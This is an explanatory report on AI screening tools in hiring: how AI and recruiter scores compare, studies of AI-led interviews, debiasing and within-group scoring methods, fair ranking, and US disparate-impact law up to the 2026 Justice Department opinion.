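The AI's shortlist was more diverse but not necessarily fairer. Going by the shares, women reached the recruiters' shortlist at 0.84 times the men's rate, while men reached the AI's shortlist at 0.65 times the women's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, only the AI's shortlist would be evidence of adverse impact, in this case against men.

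Women were more likely than men to drop out, finishing the interview at about 0.88 times the men's rate. Among everyone invited, including those who dropped out, women would have reached the recruiters' shortlist at about 0.74 times the men's rate, while men would have reached the AI's shortlist at about 0.74 times the women's rate.

Whether either result is unfair depends on how good the applicants were. The women who finished may have been stronger on average, since more women had dropped out. Or the AI may have given higher scores to a way of speaking that is more common among women. The evaluators could have reacted to an applicant's voice or face, which the AI never received, and this might have biased them or given them useful information. There were only four evaluators, so one person's habits could have affected a large share of the scores.

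### Which scores predicted more?

A year after the applicants applied, Avery and colleagues searched for them on LinkedIn and found about 80%. They recorded who had a new job or role, who had gone from unemployment into work, and who had a senior job title. These outcomes come from the whole labour market, so they don't depend on one employer's decision.

An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for recruiters' scores. Among unemployed applicants, the same difference in score was associated with a 7.9 point higher chance of finding work for AI scores and 1.2 points for recruiters' scores. The AI's advantage was statistically clear for predicting seniority but borderline for the other two outcomes.

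Neither the AI's scores nor the recruiters' scores predicted much about who found a new job or role. The AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation and the recruiters' about 0.6%, so a shortlist based on either would include many people who did no better than those it left out.

Getting a new job is also only a rough proxy for being good at one. People may change jobs because they dislike the old one, and a senior title may reflect a career that was well under way before the interview. The measure may also be circular, because the interview platform served more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and some applicants may later have faced the same scoring system elsewhere. Its scores could then help predict who found work even if they were unrelated to how well people work.

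Avery and colleagues found that the scores predicted these outcomes about equally well for men and women, and for minority and other applicants. This is evidence against differential validity, but it doesn't rule out bias. A scorer could add the same bonus to every woman's score and still rank applicants within each gender just as accurately. A better test would compare later outcomes for men and women with the same score.

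The researchers also looked at why the recruiters predicted less well. A recruiter's score for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with each later score, while the AI's correlations were around 0.5. Adding the later questions barely improved the recruiters' predictions, which suggests that they formed an early impression and kept to it. Their average scores also rose over the day, and scores given late in the day were less predictive. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, which made it hard to distinguish between applicants.

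These habits reduce efficiency and can be unfair to individuals. A poor first answer or an early appointment may keep someone off the shortlist, whatever group they belong to. An AI that applies the same rule all day avoids this inconsistency, but the rule may be a bad one, which the AI would then apply to every applicant.

### When AI asks the questions and people decide

An AI can also ask the questions and leave the judging to people, as in the experiment by Jabarian and Henkel mentioned earlier. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions was hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. One group of applicants was interviewed by a recruiter, another by an AI voice agent, and a third could choose between them. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and recruiters considered both the test and the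 interview when deciding on offers.

Zhao and Wei report that the main comparison covered 53,660 applications. In the 2025 version of the study, 9.73% of applicants interviewed by AI received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people, a 12% increase, or about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

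Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the extra offers. Recruiters gave AI-led interviews fewer low scores, and they might have judged applicants more kindly when they hadn't conducted the interview themselves. But if they had lowered their standards, the people they hired should have been less productive. Jabarian and Henkel report in the September 2026 version of their paper that workers hired after AI-led interviews were no less productive. They attribute the gains to more consistent interviews, which gave recruiters more relevant information.

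These results are about efficiency, and the recruiters had not expected them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of those surveyed had predicted that AI-led interviews would be of lower quality. But recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

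In a survey of applicants, about 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. Feeling fairly treated matters in itself, but these answers can't show whether equally able men and women received offers at the same rate. People still made the final decisions, so any bias in those decisions could remain.

When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. But in the AI group, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of the interviews. Such failures would be unfair if they affected some groups more than others, for example people whose speech the software can't recognise.

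PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm and renewed a research partnership with it.

### Does an AI report improve a recruiter's choices?

In the experiments by Aka and colleagues, recruiters received an AI's grades as well as the applicant's answers. The frontend experiment described earlier changed both the applicant pool and the information recruiters had. Another of their experiments separated these two changes, using 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job who had all completed the AI interview. It randomly assigned half of them to recruiters who saw the AI report and half to recruiters who saw only the résumé and its keyword score.

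Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. They passed 46% of those chosen with the AI report and 29% of those chosen without it, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 34 points). In the frontend experiment, 54% of the finalists from the AI process passed, compared with 34% from the ordinary process. With only 35 finalists on each side, chance could explain that gap, although it became statistically significant after adjustment for differences between candidates.

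The frontend comparison also favoured the AI process slightly because its recruiters had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from. In one simulation, that advantage was 4.5 points, much smaller than the gap. The results are good evidence that the report helped recruiters find people whom hiring managers would pass, but they don't show how those people performed at work.

The report mainly helped people with little experience on their résumés. In the frontend experiment, the third of candidates whose ranking improved most under the AI score had an average of 2.7 years' experience, compared with 5.6 years for the third who did worst. The first group was also younger. This may be fairer to beginners who have the skills but no track record. But an older applicant could lose a place as a result, and whether that is fair depends on how well the AI measures the skills the job needs.

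### A case where recruiters chose more women

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* provides the clearest evidence in the other direction. Kaya, who works for the Danish job portal Jobindex, and Bogers examined 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters searched a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact. For each vacancy, software first offered a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter could use or skip. The platform hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

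The researchers compared the shares of women and men in the database who were chosen:

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the software's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.85 |

The first row is hypothetical because it assumes that Jobindex would have contacted the software's top-ranked candidates without human review. The software may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. Recruiters who looked at the software's list chose women from it at a higher rate than its ranking would have, giving a ratio of 0.79, and they reached 0.88 when they went on to search for themselves.

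It isn't clear that seeing the list made recruiters fairer, because they chose which vacancies to use it for, based partly on the industry and how hard the post was to fill. The last two rows therefore cover different kinds of job. The comparison between software and recruiters is more reliable. On the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the software's own picks would have produced a ratio of 0.71.

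This was sourcing, not screening, because the people in the database had not applied for these jobs. The ratios also don't account for whether the candidates were qualified. If Jobindex handled more vacancies in trades with few women, even a fair recruiter would have contacted fewer women. Still, the result shows that removing humans from the process can make it less balanced.

### What recruiters do with the scores

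In most hiring, someone still decides what to do with a score or recommendation. In *After the Algorithms* (2024), a study of diversity in hiring at a large company with many sites, Bursell and Roumbanis call such decisions "meta-algorithmic judgments". These decisions can correct an algorithm's bias, pass it on or add a new one.

People can follow biased advice closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between applicants with advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose applicants from each racial group at about the same rate when they had no advice or the advice favoured no group. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. The résumés were invented and nobody's job was at stake, so recruiters with time and responsibility might resist biased advice more. But the experiment shows that people who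 seem unbiased on their own may not notice or correct bias in a recommendation.

A better tool can also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites research by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. An employer that relies on experienced staff to catch an accurate tool's mistakes may therefore catch fewer than it expects.

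Other recruiters give software less weight. The same paper cites an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. Jabarian and Henkel found that when an AI had led the interview, the customer service recruiters gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. That could change which groups benefit, because a language test may produce gaps of its own.

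Even a recruiter who often disagrees with the software may remove only a little of its bias. Suppose an assessment recommends 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.60, while a recruiter working alone would pass 40% of each group. If the recruiter follows the software for three-quarters of applicants, chosen at random, and decides independently on the rest, 47.5% of group A and 32.5% of group B will pass. The ratio rises only to 0.68. To reach 0.80, the recruiter would have to decide independently on more than half of the applicants, which would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

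## Can differences between groups be reduced, and at what cost?

Employers and vendors can narrow the differences between groups by adjusting scores, changing the model or choosing another kind of assessment. These changes may lose almost no accuracy if the model relied on something the job doesn't require, or on information that another feature also provides. They lose more if the feature that separates the groups is one of the few that predict performance. If the aim is equal pass rates, ranking applicants within their own group loses the least accuracy, but the United States banned that method in 1991.

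### Ranking people within their own group

The US Employment Service developed the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) in the 1940s, and state employment offices used it to choose which jobseekers to refer to employers. On average, Black test-takers scored about one standard deviation below white test-takers, and Hispanic test-takers scored about half a standard deviation below white test-takers.

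Gottfredson recounts in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that the service decided in 1980 to remove these gaps by converting raw scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. For one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Offices then referred people in order of percentile. Applicants didn't know about the conversion, and few employers understood it.

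A small example comes from the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 study of the test. White applicants keep their scores in this example:

| Applicant | Group | Percentile among everyone | Score after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | White | 65 | 65 |
| 3 | White | 63 | 63 |
| 4 | Black | 60 | 82 |
| 5 | White | 58 | 58 |
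| 6 | White | 57 | 57 |
| 7 | White | 54 | 54 |
| 8 | Black | 51 | 73 |
| 9 | Black | 48 | 70 |
| 10 | Black | 38 | 60 |

Suppose an employer asks to see four people. Under the original percentiles, the office refers applicants 1 to 4, one of whom is Black. After the adjustment, it refers applicants 4, 8, 1 and 9, three of whom are Black. The order within each group stays the same, so the employer still sees the highest scorers from both groups. But applicants 2 and 3 lose their places to applicants 8 and 9, who have lower raw scores.

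In 1986 the Justice Department threatened to sue, arguing that the practice discriminated against applicants outside the minority groups. The service agreed not to expand it until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had studied it. In 1989 the committee recommended that some form of adjustment continue.

The committee's main reason was that the test predicted performance only modestly, with an average validity of about 0.30. A test like that turns away many people who would do the job well, and it turns away a larger share of them in the group with lower scores. The committee illustrated this with 136 working carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work:

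| | Good work, passed | Good work, failed | Poor work, passed | Poor work, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White carpenters | 60 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Black carpenters | 8 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

Among those who did good work, 15% of the white carpenters and 50% of the Black carpenters failed the test, which looks unfair to Black carpenters. But among those who passed, 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black carpenters did poor work, so the test overpredicted Black carpenters' performance. Both findings hold if the supervisors rated everyone fairly. When groups differ in scores and performance, an imperfect test generally can't make both rates equal across groups.

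The committee gave more weight to the good workers who failed. It also considered a smaller adjustment that would give good workers in each group about the same chance of referral:

points added = (1 − validity²) × gap between the groups' averages

At a validity of 0.30, this adds 91% of the gap, almost as much as within-group scoring. A perfect test would need no adjustment.

The committee estimated that within-group scoring would reduce accuracy only slightly. If offices referred 20% of majority applicants, they would refer about 4% of minority applicants by ranking everyone on raw scores, and 20% by scoring within groups. Within-group scoring would lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 in a second estimate that allowed for the test's tendency to overpredict Black workers' performance slightly. Such a loss matters more to an employer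 with 20 good candidates per post than to one with three.

Critics accused the committee of presenting a political preference as science. Gottfredson points out that the test wrongly rejects some low scorers of every race, while only Black and Hispanic applicants received extra points. Those who gained referrals were also mostly the higher scorers in these groups, not the low scorers who had been wrongly rejected. But Gottfredson accepts that if an employer is determined to have equal pass rates, within-group scoring is the method that harms prediction least.

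The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned score adjustments based on race, sex or ethnicity. According to Gottfredson, its sponsors accepted the ban because they were trying to show that the legislation was not a quota bill.

### What vendors do instead

Vendors now change the model before anyone applies. Raghavan and colleagues found that several companies, including HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire, follow a similar routine. They train a model, test it for adverse impact and, if it fails, change the model or its data and test again. HireVue and pymetrics removed features that were highly correlated with a protected characteristic, or gave them less weight, and said that this could have little effect on accuracy.

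The vendor uses people's race and sex during development, but the finished model doesn't receive them. Two applicants with identical results therefore get identical scores, whatever their group. US courts had not tested the legality of this approach when Raghavan and colleagues wrote.

Test developers had tried something similar with exam questions. In 1976 five Black candidates failed an Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents, and the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued on their behalf. Under the settlement, the exam's developers had to favour questions on which Black and white candidates did about equally well and questions that at least 40% of candidates answered correctly.

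After three years, the score gap had narrowed only modestly. The two requirements conflicted because gaps are smallest on very easy and very hard questions, and the 40% rule excluded the hard ones. The National Academies also warned that choosing questions this way makes a test less accurate, since moderately difficult questions distinguish best between candidates.

Constrained learning builds the aim into training instead of editing features afterwards. In a simple version, the software looks for the weights that minimise

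prediction error + μ × (average score in group A − average score in group B)²

where μ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. At zero, the software ignores the gap. As μ rises, weight shifts away from features on which the groups differ. A related method strips information about group membership out of the data before training.

An invented assessment with a word puzzle and a picture puzzle shows how the methods compare. Within each group, results on the two puzzles are unrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.30 with job performance. Group B's average is 0.6 standard deviations below group A's on the word puzzle and 0.2 below on the picture puzzle. If scores follow bell curves and half of group A passes, the results are:

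| Method | Validity within each group | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Use both puzzles equally | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Remove the word puzzle | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Reduce its weight until the ratio reaches 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Use both and score within groups | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Removing the word puzzle reduces validity by nearly a third, because it provided information that the picture puzzle doesn't. Giving the word puzzle less weight instead preserves a little of that information, and within-group scoring preserves all of it.

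Changing the model to help group B also reorders people within each group, so one of group B's strongest members can lose a place. Suppose one applicant from group B scores 90 on words and 60 on pictures, while another scores 60 and 65. The first applicant leads by 150 points to 125 when both puzzles count, but trails by 60 to 65 when the word puzzle is removed.

### Treating close scores as ties

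Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don’t let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, warn that removing correlated data can discard highly predictive information. They propose a form of banding, in which an employer treats scores as tied if they are too close to distinguish reliably, then uses other criteria to choose among the people in the band. A common formula for the width of a band is

width = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − retest correlation))

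Even a test with a retest correlation of 0.90 gives a band 0.88 standard deviations wide. In the example of ten applicants, a band that started at the 71st percentile would reach down to the 37th, so all ten would tie. If an employer picked four of them at random, an average of 1.6 would be Black, compared with one under the original ranking and three under within-group scoring.

Banding ranks applicants by band but treats all scores within a band as equal, whatever the applicant's group. If the employer then chooses at random within a band, accuracy can fall sharply. The National Academies estimated that referring people at random from everyone above a minimum score would reduce the GATB's correlation with performance from 0.22 to 0.13 or less, and minority applicants would still be referred at a much lower rate. An employer who uses a good interview to choose within the band should lose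 less accuracy.

Salem and colleagues would also let the uncertainty vary from person to person. An employer might be confident that a score of 90 beats an 83 from someone of a similar background, yet be unable to rank it against an 85 from someone whose group the test tends to underrate. Doing this properly requires knowing how far the test underrates each kind of applicant, and evidence of this is seldom available.

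### When a fairer model costs almost nothing

A less discriminatory model can be almost as accurate if the features provide much of the same information. Suppose results on the two puzzles now correlate at 0.9 within each group, and everything else stays the same. A model that uses both puzzles has a validity of 0.31 and an impact ratio of 0.68. A model that uses only the picture puzzle has a validity of 0.30 and an impact ratio of 0.84. The word puzzle adds almost no information about performance but widens the gap between the groups.

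Assessments that record dozens of measurements probably contain many such overlaps. Raghavan and colleagues observe that searching for a less discriminatory alternative used to be difficult and expensive, but software can now try many combinations of features at trivial cost.

A fairer model may also predict real performance better if the target variable was biased. In the earlier example of managers who overlooked good employees in group B, a model that correctly gave those employees high scores would look less accurate when checked against the managers' ratings, because those ratings were too low.

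An accurate model that avoids the gap between groups may not exist if the groups differ in a skill the job needs. If a job requires fluent Spanish and fewer applicants from one group speak it, any accurate test of Spanish will show the gap. The employer could reduce the gap by teaching the language after hiring, but not by finding a better test.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether two models are equally accurate. With 100 employees, the typical chance error in a correlation of 0.30 is about 0.09, so a developer could easily mistake a validity of 0.22 for one of 0.30. Chance also affects the measured gap between groups, so a developer who tries 200 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap will probably find a larger gap when new people take the assessment.

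### Validity against group differences

Employers can also switch to a different kind of assessment. Psychologists long thought that cognitive tests were among the best predictors of job performance, but these tests also had some of the largest racial gaps in scores. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, describes the conventional wisdom that giving cognitive tests less weight reduces adverse impact but also greatly reduces validity.

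Newer estimates have weakened that belief. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compared their revised averages with the most widely cited earlier ones, which date from 1998. The last column below converts each gap into an impact ratio, assuming bell curves and a cut-off that passes half of white applicants:

| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, revised estimate | Black–white gap in standard deviations | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
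|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Situational judgement test (knowledge) | – | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

A later analysis lowered the figure for cognitive tests again, to 0.23.

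The earlier estimates were too high mainly because researchers had overcorrected for restriction of range. A large correction makes sense if an employer used the test to choose the people in the study, because the low scorers are missing. But in about 80% of the studies, current employees took the test after the employer had hired them in some other way. Their scores were usually almost as varied as those of applicants, so the estimates needed little correction.

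Some psychologists dispute the new figures. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked a sound basis for one, and critics object that these decisions are subjective and may make cognitive tests look worse than they are.

If the revised figures are right, an employer gains much less from adding a cognitive test to a structured interview. Suppose scores on the two have a correlation of 0.2. Adding the test would raise validity from 0.51 to 0.66 with the 1998 figures, but only from 0.42 to 0.48 with the revised figures, or to 0.45 if the test's own validity is 0.23. The impact ratio would fall from 0.82 to about 0.6.

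Some changes reduce differences between groups without making an assessment less accurate. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, predict job performance better than unstructured ones and have smaller racial gaps in scores.

These are averages, and results vary widely. Roughly one structured interview in ten would have a validity below 0.18. Some estimates of the racial gaps come from studies of current employees, and gaps among applicants may differ.

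The estimates don't cover games or automatically scored interviews, because Sackett and colleagues found that too little evidence had accumulated. The validity of 0.24 that Liff and colleagues reported for HireVue's interview models can't be compared directly with the 0.42 for structured interviews, because the two teams didn't make the same corrections.

### What equal pass rates can miss

Suppose an assessment passes 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would do the job well. Of the 50 who pass in each group, 40 would do well in group A but only 25 in group B, which is no better than choosing at random. The pass rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, but the assessment rejects 10 good applicants from group A and 25 from group B.

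This is an extreme case of differential validity. The GATB showed a milder one. In 72 studies that included enough Black and white workers to compare, its average correlation with performance was 0.15 for Black workers and 0.20 for white workers. De-biasing can create the same problem if the vendor removes a feature that predicts well mainly in group B. Raghavan and colleagues argue that vendors have little incentive to look for differential validity, because US rules emphasise pass rates.

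Equal pass rates in one set of applicants don't guarantee equal rates in another, which may be why adverse impact remained for some pymetrics positions after the company de-biased its models.

Within-group scoring has the same weakness if it uses national averages. The National Academies applied the GATB's national adjustments to workers in 72 jobs and set a cut-off that half of the non-minority workers in each job would pass. In the median job, 55% of the minority workers would pass. The racial gap in scores differed considerably between jobs, so a single adjustment could not be right for every job.

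Vendors can only test for differences between groups they have recorded, and few employers ask applicants about characteristics such as sexual orientation. Removing features linked to race could widen a gap for disabled applicants if the model then relies more on a measure such as reaction time, and few vendors would have the data to notice.

### Does fair ranking change who is shortlisted?

Many tools produce a ranked list instead of a pass or fail, and the four-fifths rule has no agreed equivalent for rankings. Vendors can choose a cut-off and apply the rule there, but the result depends on where they set it. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a measure called skew, which compares a group's share of a ranked list with a desired share, such as its share of the available candidates. Suppose that women are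 40% of the candidates but hold only two of the top ten places, half the desired share. If they hold six of the next ten places, they have 40% of the top 20, so a recruiter who stops after ten names sees women less well represented than one who reads all 20.

Fair-ranking methods aim to give groups similar visibility, on the assumption that recruiters will then choose them at similar rates. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by asking 142 people in Europe, recruited through an online research platform, to shortlist one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20 for ten jobs. Half of the invented candidates had European names and half non-European, and the researchers designed the two groups to be equally qualified.

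Participants saw three kinds of list. One ranked candidates by their fitness for the job, as other people had rated it. A "discriminatory" list moved European candidates towards the top, and a "positive action" list did the same for non-European candidates. The table shows the non-European candidates' shortlisting rate divided by the Europeans' rate, including the results for the conditions in which participants relied most on the order of the list:

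| List | All conditions | Strongest reliance on order |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by fitness | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| European candidates favoured | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Non-European candidates favoured | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The order of candidates clearly affected whom participants chose, and favouring non-European candidates in the ranking almost closed the gap. But these candidates reached equality only when placed at the top, while European candidates placed there gained a clear advantage. Ranking by fitness gave the two groups about equal visibility, but participants still chose more Europeans.

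A foreign name alone made little difference. Participants shortlisted 18% of the non-European candidates who had worked and studied in Europe, compared with 17% of Europeans. The rate was 12% for recent migrants, whose profiles listed foreign employers and universities and described their experience in less common terms. The wording probably explains part of this difference, because people who could not see names or institutions also gave recent migrants slightly lower fitness ratings.

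The participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers tested much more extreme lists than a typical fair-ranking method would produce. In separate interviews, however, 12 people with recruiting experience raised similar concerns about foreign candidates, including language, relocation costs and unfamiliar employers.

Earlier results also varied by job. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite an experiment in which fair ranking helped underrepresented candidates in some jobs but had less effect in jobs such as moving assistance, where people had persistent gender preferences. In another experiment, showing more candidates of the underrepresented sex made no difference for nannies or urologists. When LinkedIn introduced fair ranking in its recruiting tool, the number of messages recruiters sent did not change significantly, but it remained unclear whether women received more of them.

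Even unbiased managers can undo much of the effect of balancing a shortlist, as in the earlier simulation of shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis show that how much they undo depends on how closely the software's scores match the manager's. If the scores are unrelated, women keep their 50% share. If they match perfectly, balancing the shortlist has no effect on who gets hired. The estimated correlation between the scores averaged 0.43 across the technology firms' jobs, and was higher in finance (0.49) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35).

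They therefore propose software that predicts both a candidate's quality and the manager's likely opinion of the candidate. It shortlists good candidates while keeping the managers' predicted scores for the men and women on the list as similar as possible. In their simulations, this raised women's share of hires more than other fairness rules did, without a substantial loss of quality. But the method still requires equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist, which means setting a separate cut-off for each sex.

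## What does the law ask of a screening tool, and who is liable?

US law lets an employer use a test that one group passes less often than another if the test is related to the job and the employer hasn't refused an equally effective alternative that would do less harm. An employer that can't justify such a test is liable even if it bought the test from a vendor. The main question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether the vendor is liable too, and no court has yet decided the case on its merits. The federal government stopped pursuing claims based on unequal pass rates after a 2025 executive order, while several states, New York City and the European Union have made their own rules.

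### A disparate-impact case in three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company introduced a written test. It also required a high-school education for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

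The lower courts found that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate, but the company still lost because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself in 1991, and such a case now has three steps.

First, the applicant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. A statistically significant gap, like the one between pass rates of 60% and 42% in the earlier example, would usually be enough. A comparison between the company's workforce and the local population usually wouldn't be enough, because the difference might come from who applied. If the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, the 1991 Act lets the applicant challenge the whole process. This could matter for software that combines the results of a game, an interview and a résumé review into one score.

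Second, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Employers normally use the kinds of validity evidence described earlier. Title VII doesn't define either phrase, and much of the current dispute is about how demanding they are.

Third, even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. In the example of the two overlapping puzzles, dropping the word puzzle lowered validity from 0.31 to 0.30 and raised the impact ratio from 0.68 to 0.84. An applicant would argue that a loss of 0.01 is too small for anyone to notice, and the employer would argue that a less accurate test is not equally effective. The applicant needs the vendor's data to make this case, which usually means suing first and obtaining the records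 through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

Age and disability fall under separate statutes. In an age case, the employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that only employees, not applicants, can bring age claims based on disparate impact.

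Disability law is more favourable to applicants in one respect, because one person can sue without statistics about a group. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers tests that screen out an individual because of a disability. The ACLU's autistic client would not need the missing figures on how autistic people as a group do on ADEPT-15.

A disparate treatment claim requires none of these steps. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Such a rule would be discriminatory in itself, regardless of the pass rates.

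### A balanced final result is no defence

An employer might hope to offset an unequal test by favouring the disadvantaged group later. The state of Connecticut tried this defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), after using a written test to decide which employees it would consider for promotion to supervisor:

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio of Black to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
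| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Black candidates ended up with the higher promotion rate, but four who had failed the test sued. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the final result was no defence. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that a person shut out by an unjustified test gains nothing from someone else's promotion. The dissenters thought that disparate impact was a claim about groups, so a group that had done well overall had no complaint. They also warned that employers who couldn't afford to validate their tests might turn to quotas.

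Under *Teal*, an applicant can challenge a screen without waiting to see whom the employer hires. The ruling is less useful when small gaps accumulate over several steps, because the applicant would still have to show either which practice caused the disparity or that the steps can't be separated.

### Why the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard

Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies use the four-fifths rule only to judge when a difference in selection rates generally deserves attention. Congress never enacted the rule, and the EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that, under Title VII, it can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Courts have often given weight to the guidelines but don't have to follow them.

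The guidelines treat the rule as a rough guide. A ratio above 0.8 can still be evidence of adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant. A lower ratio may be weak evidence if it is based on only a few people. Courts often rely on significance tests instead. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 99% of white police officers and more than 98% of Black officers had passed a drug test, a ratio of about 0.99. A federal appeals court still held that the officers had met the first step, because the difference over several years was too large to be chance.

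A vendor's promise to comply with the four-fifths rule therefore means less than it may seem to. A ratio of 0.9 meets the rule but can still support a discrimination claim if there are enough applicants, and pymetrics' overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.90. A ratio of 0.6, which fails the rule, doesn't make an assessment unlawful if the employer can justify it and the applicant can't identify a suitable alternative.

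### The federal government turns against disparate impact

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. It aimed to end the use of disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped disparate impact from their civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

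In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

It argues that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who fears liability has reason to keep adjusting its decisions until the groups are selected at equal rates, which means deciding by race. It adds that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and that the government can't avoid this ban by pressing private employers to discriminate.

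The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city had broken Title VII. An employer could throw out results for this reason only if it had a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The Court left open whether disparate-impact law was constitutional.

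The opinion doesn't conclude that the courts must strike the statute down. It reads the statute narrowly enough to save it, as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, and revises all three steps:

| Step | Text of Title VII | The opinion's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact | The applicant must plead and prove that this practice, and no outside factor, caused it |
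| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Selection procedures are presumed job-related, and only those with no plausible link to the job fail |
| Alternative | The applicant can win if the employer refuses a suitable alternative | The applicant must always prove that an equally effective alternative exists, and reasonable doubt about its cost or effectiveness favours the employer |

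The change to the second step matters most for automated assessments. The Justice Department said in its announcement that employers could use aptitude tests if they were reasonable, useful or served a valid business purpose. Almost any commercial assessment would meet that standard. A vendor could probably meet it by pointing out that the model gives higher scores for traits found among an employer's best staff, without showing that high scorers perform better. The result for the overlapping puzzles would also change at the third step, because an employer could easily raise doubts about whether 0.30 is as good as 0.31.

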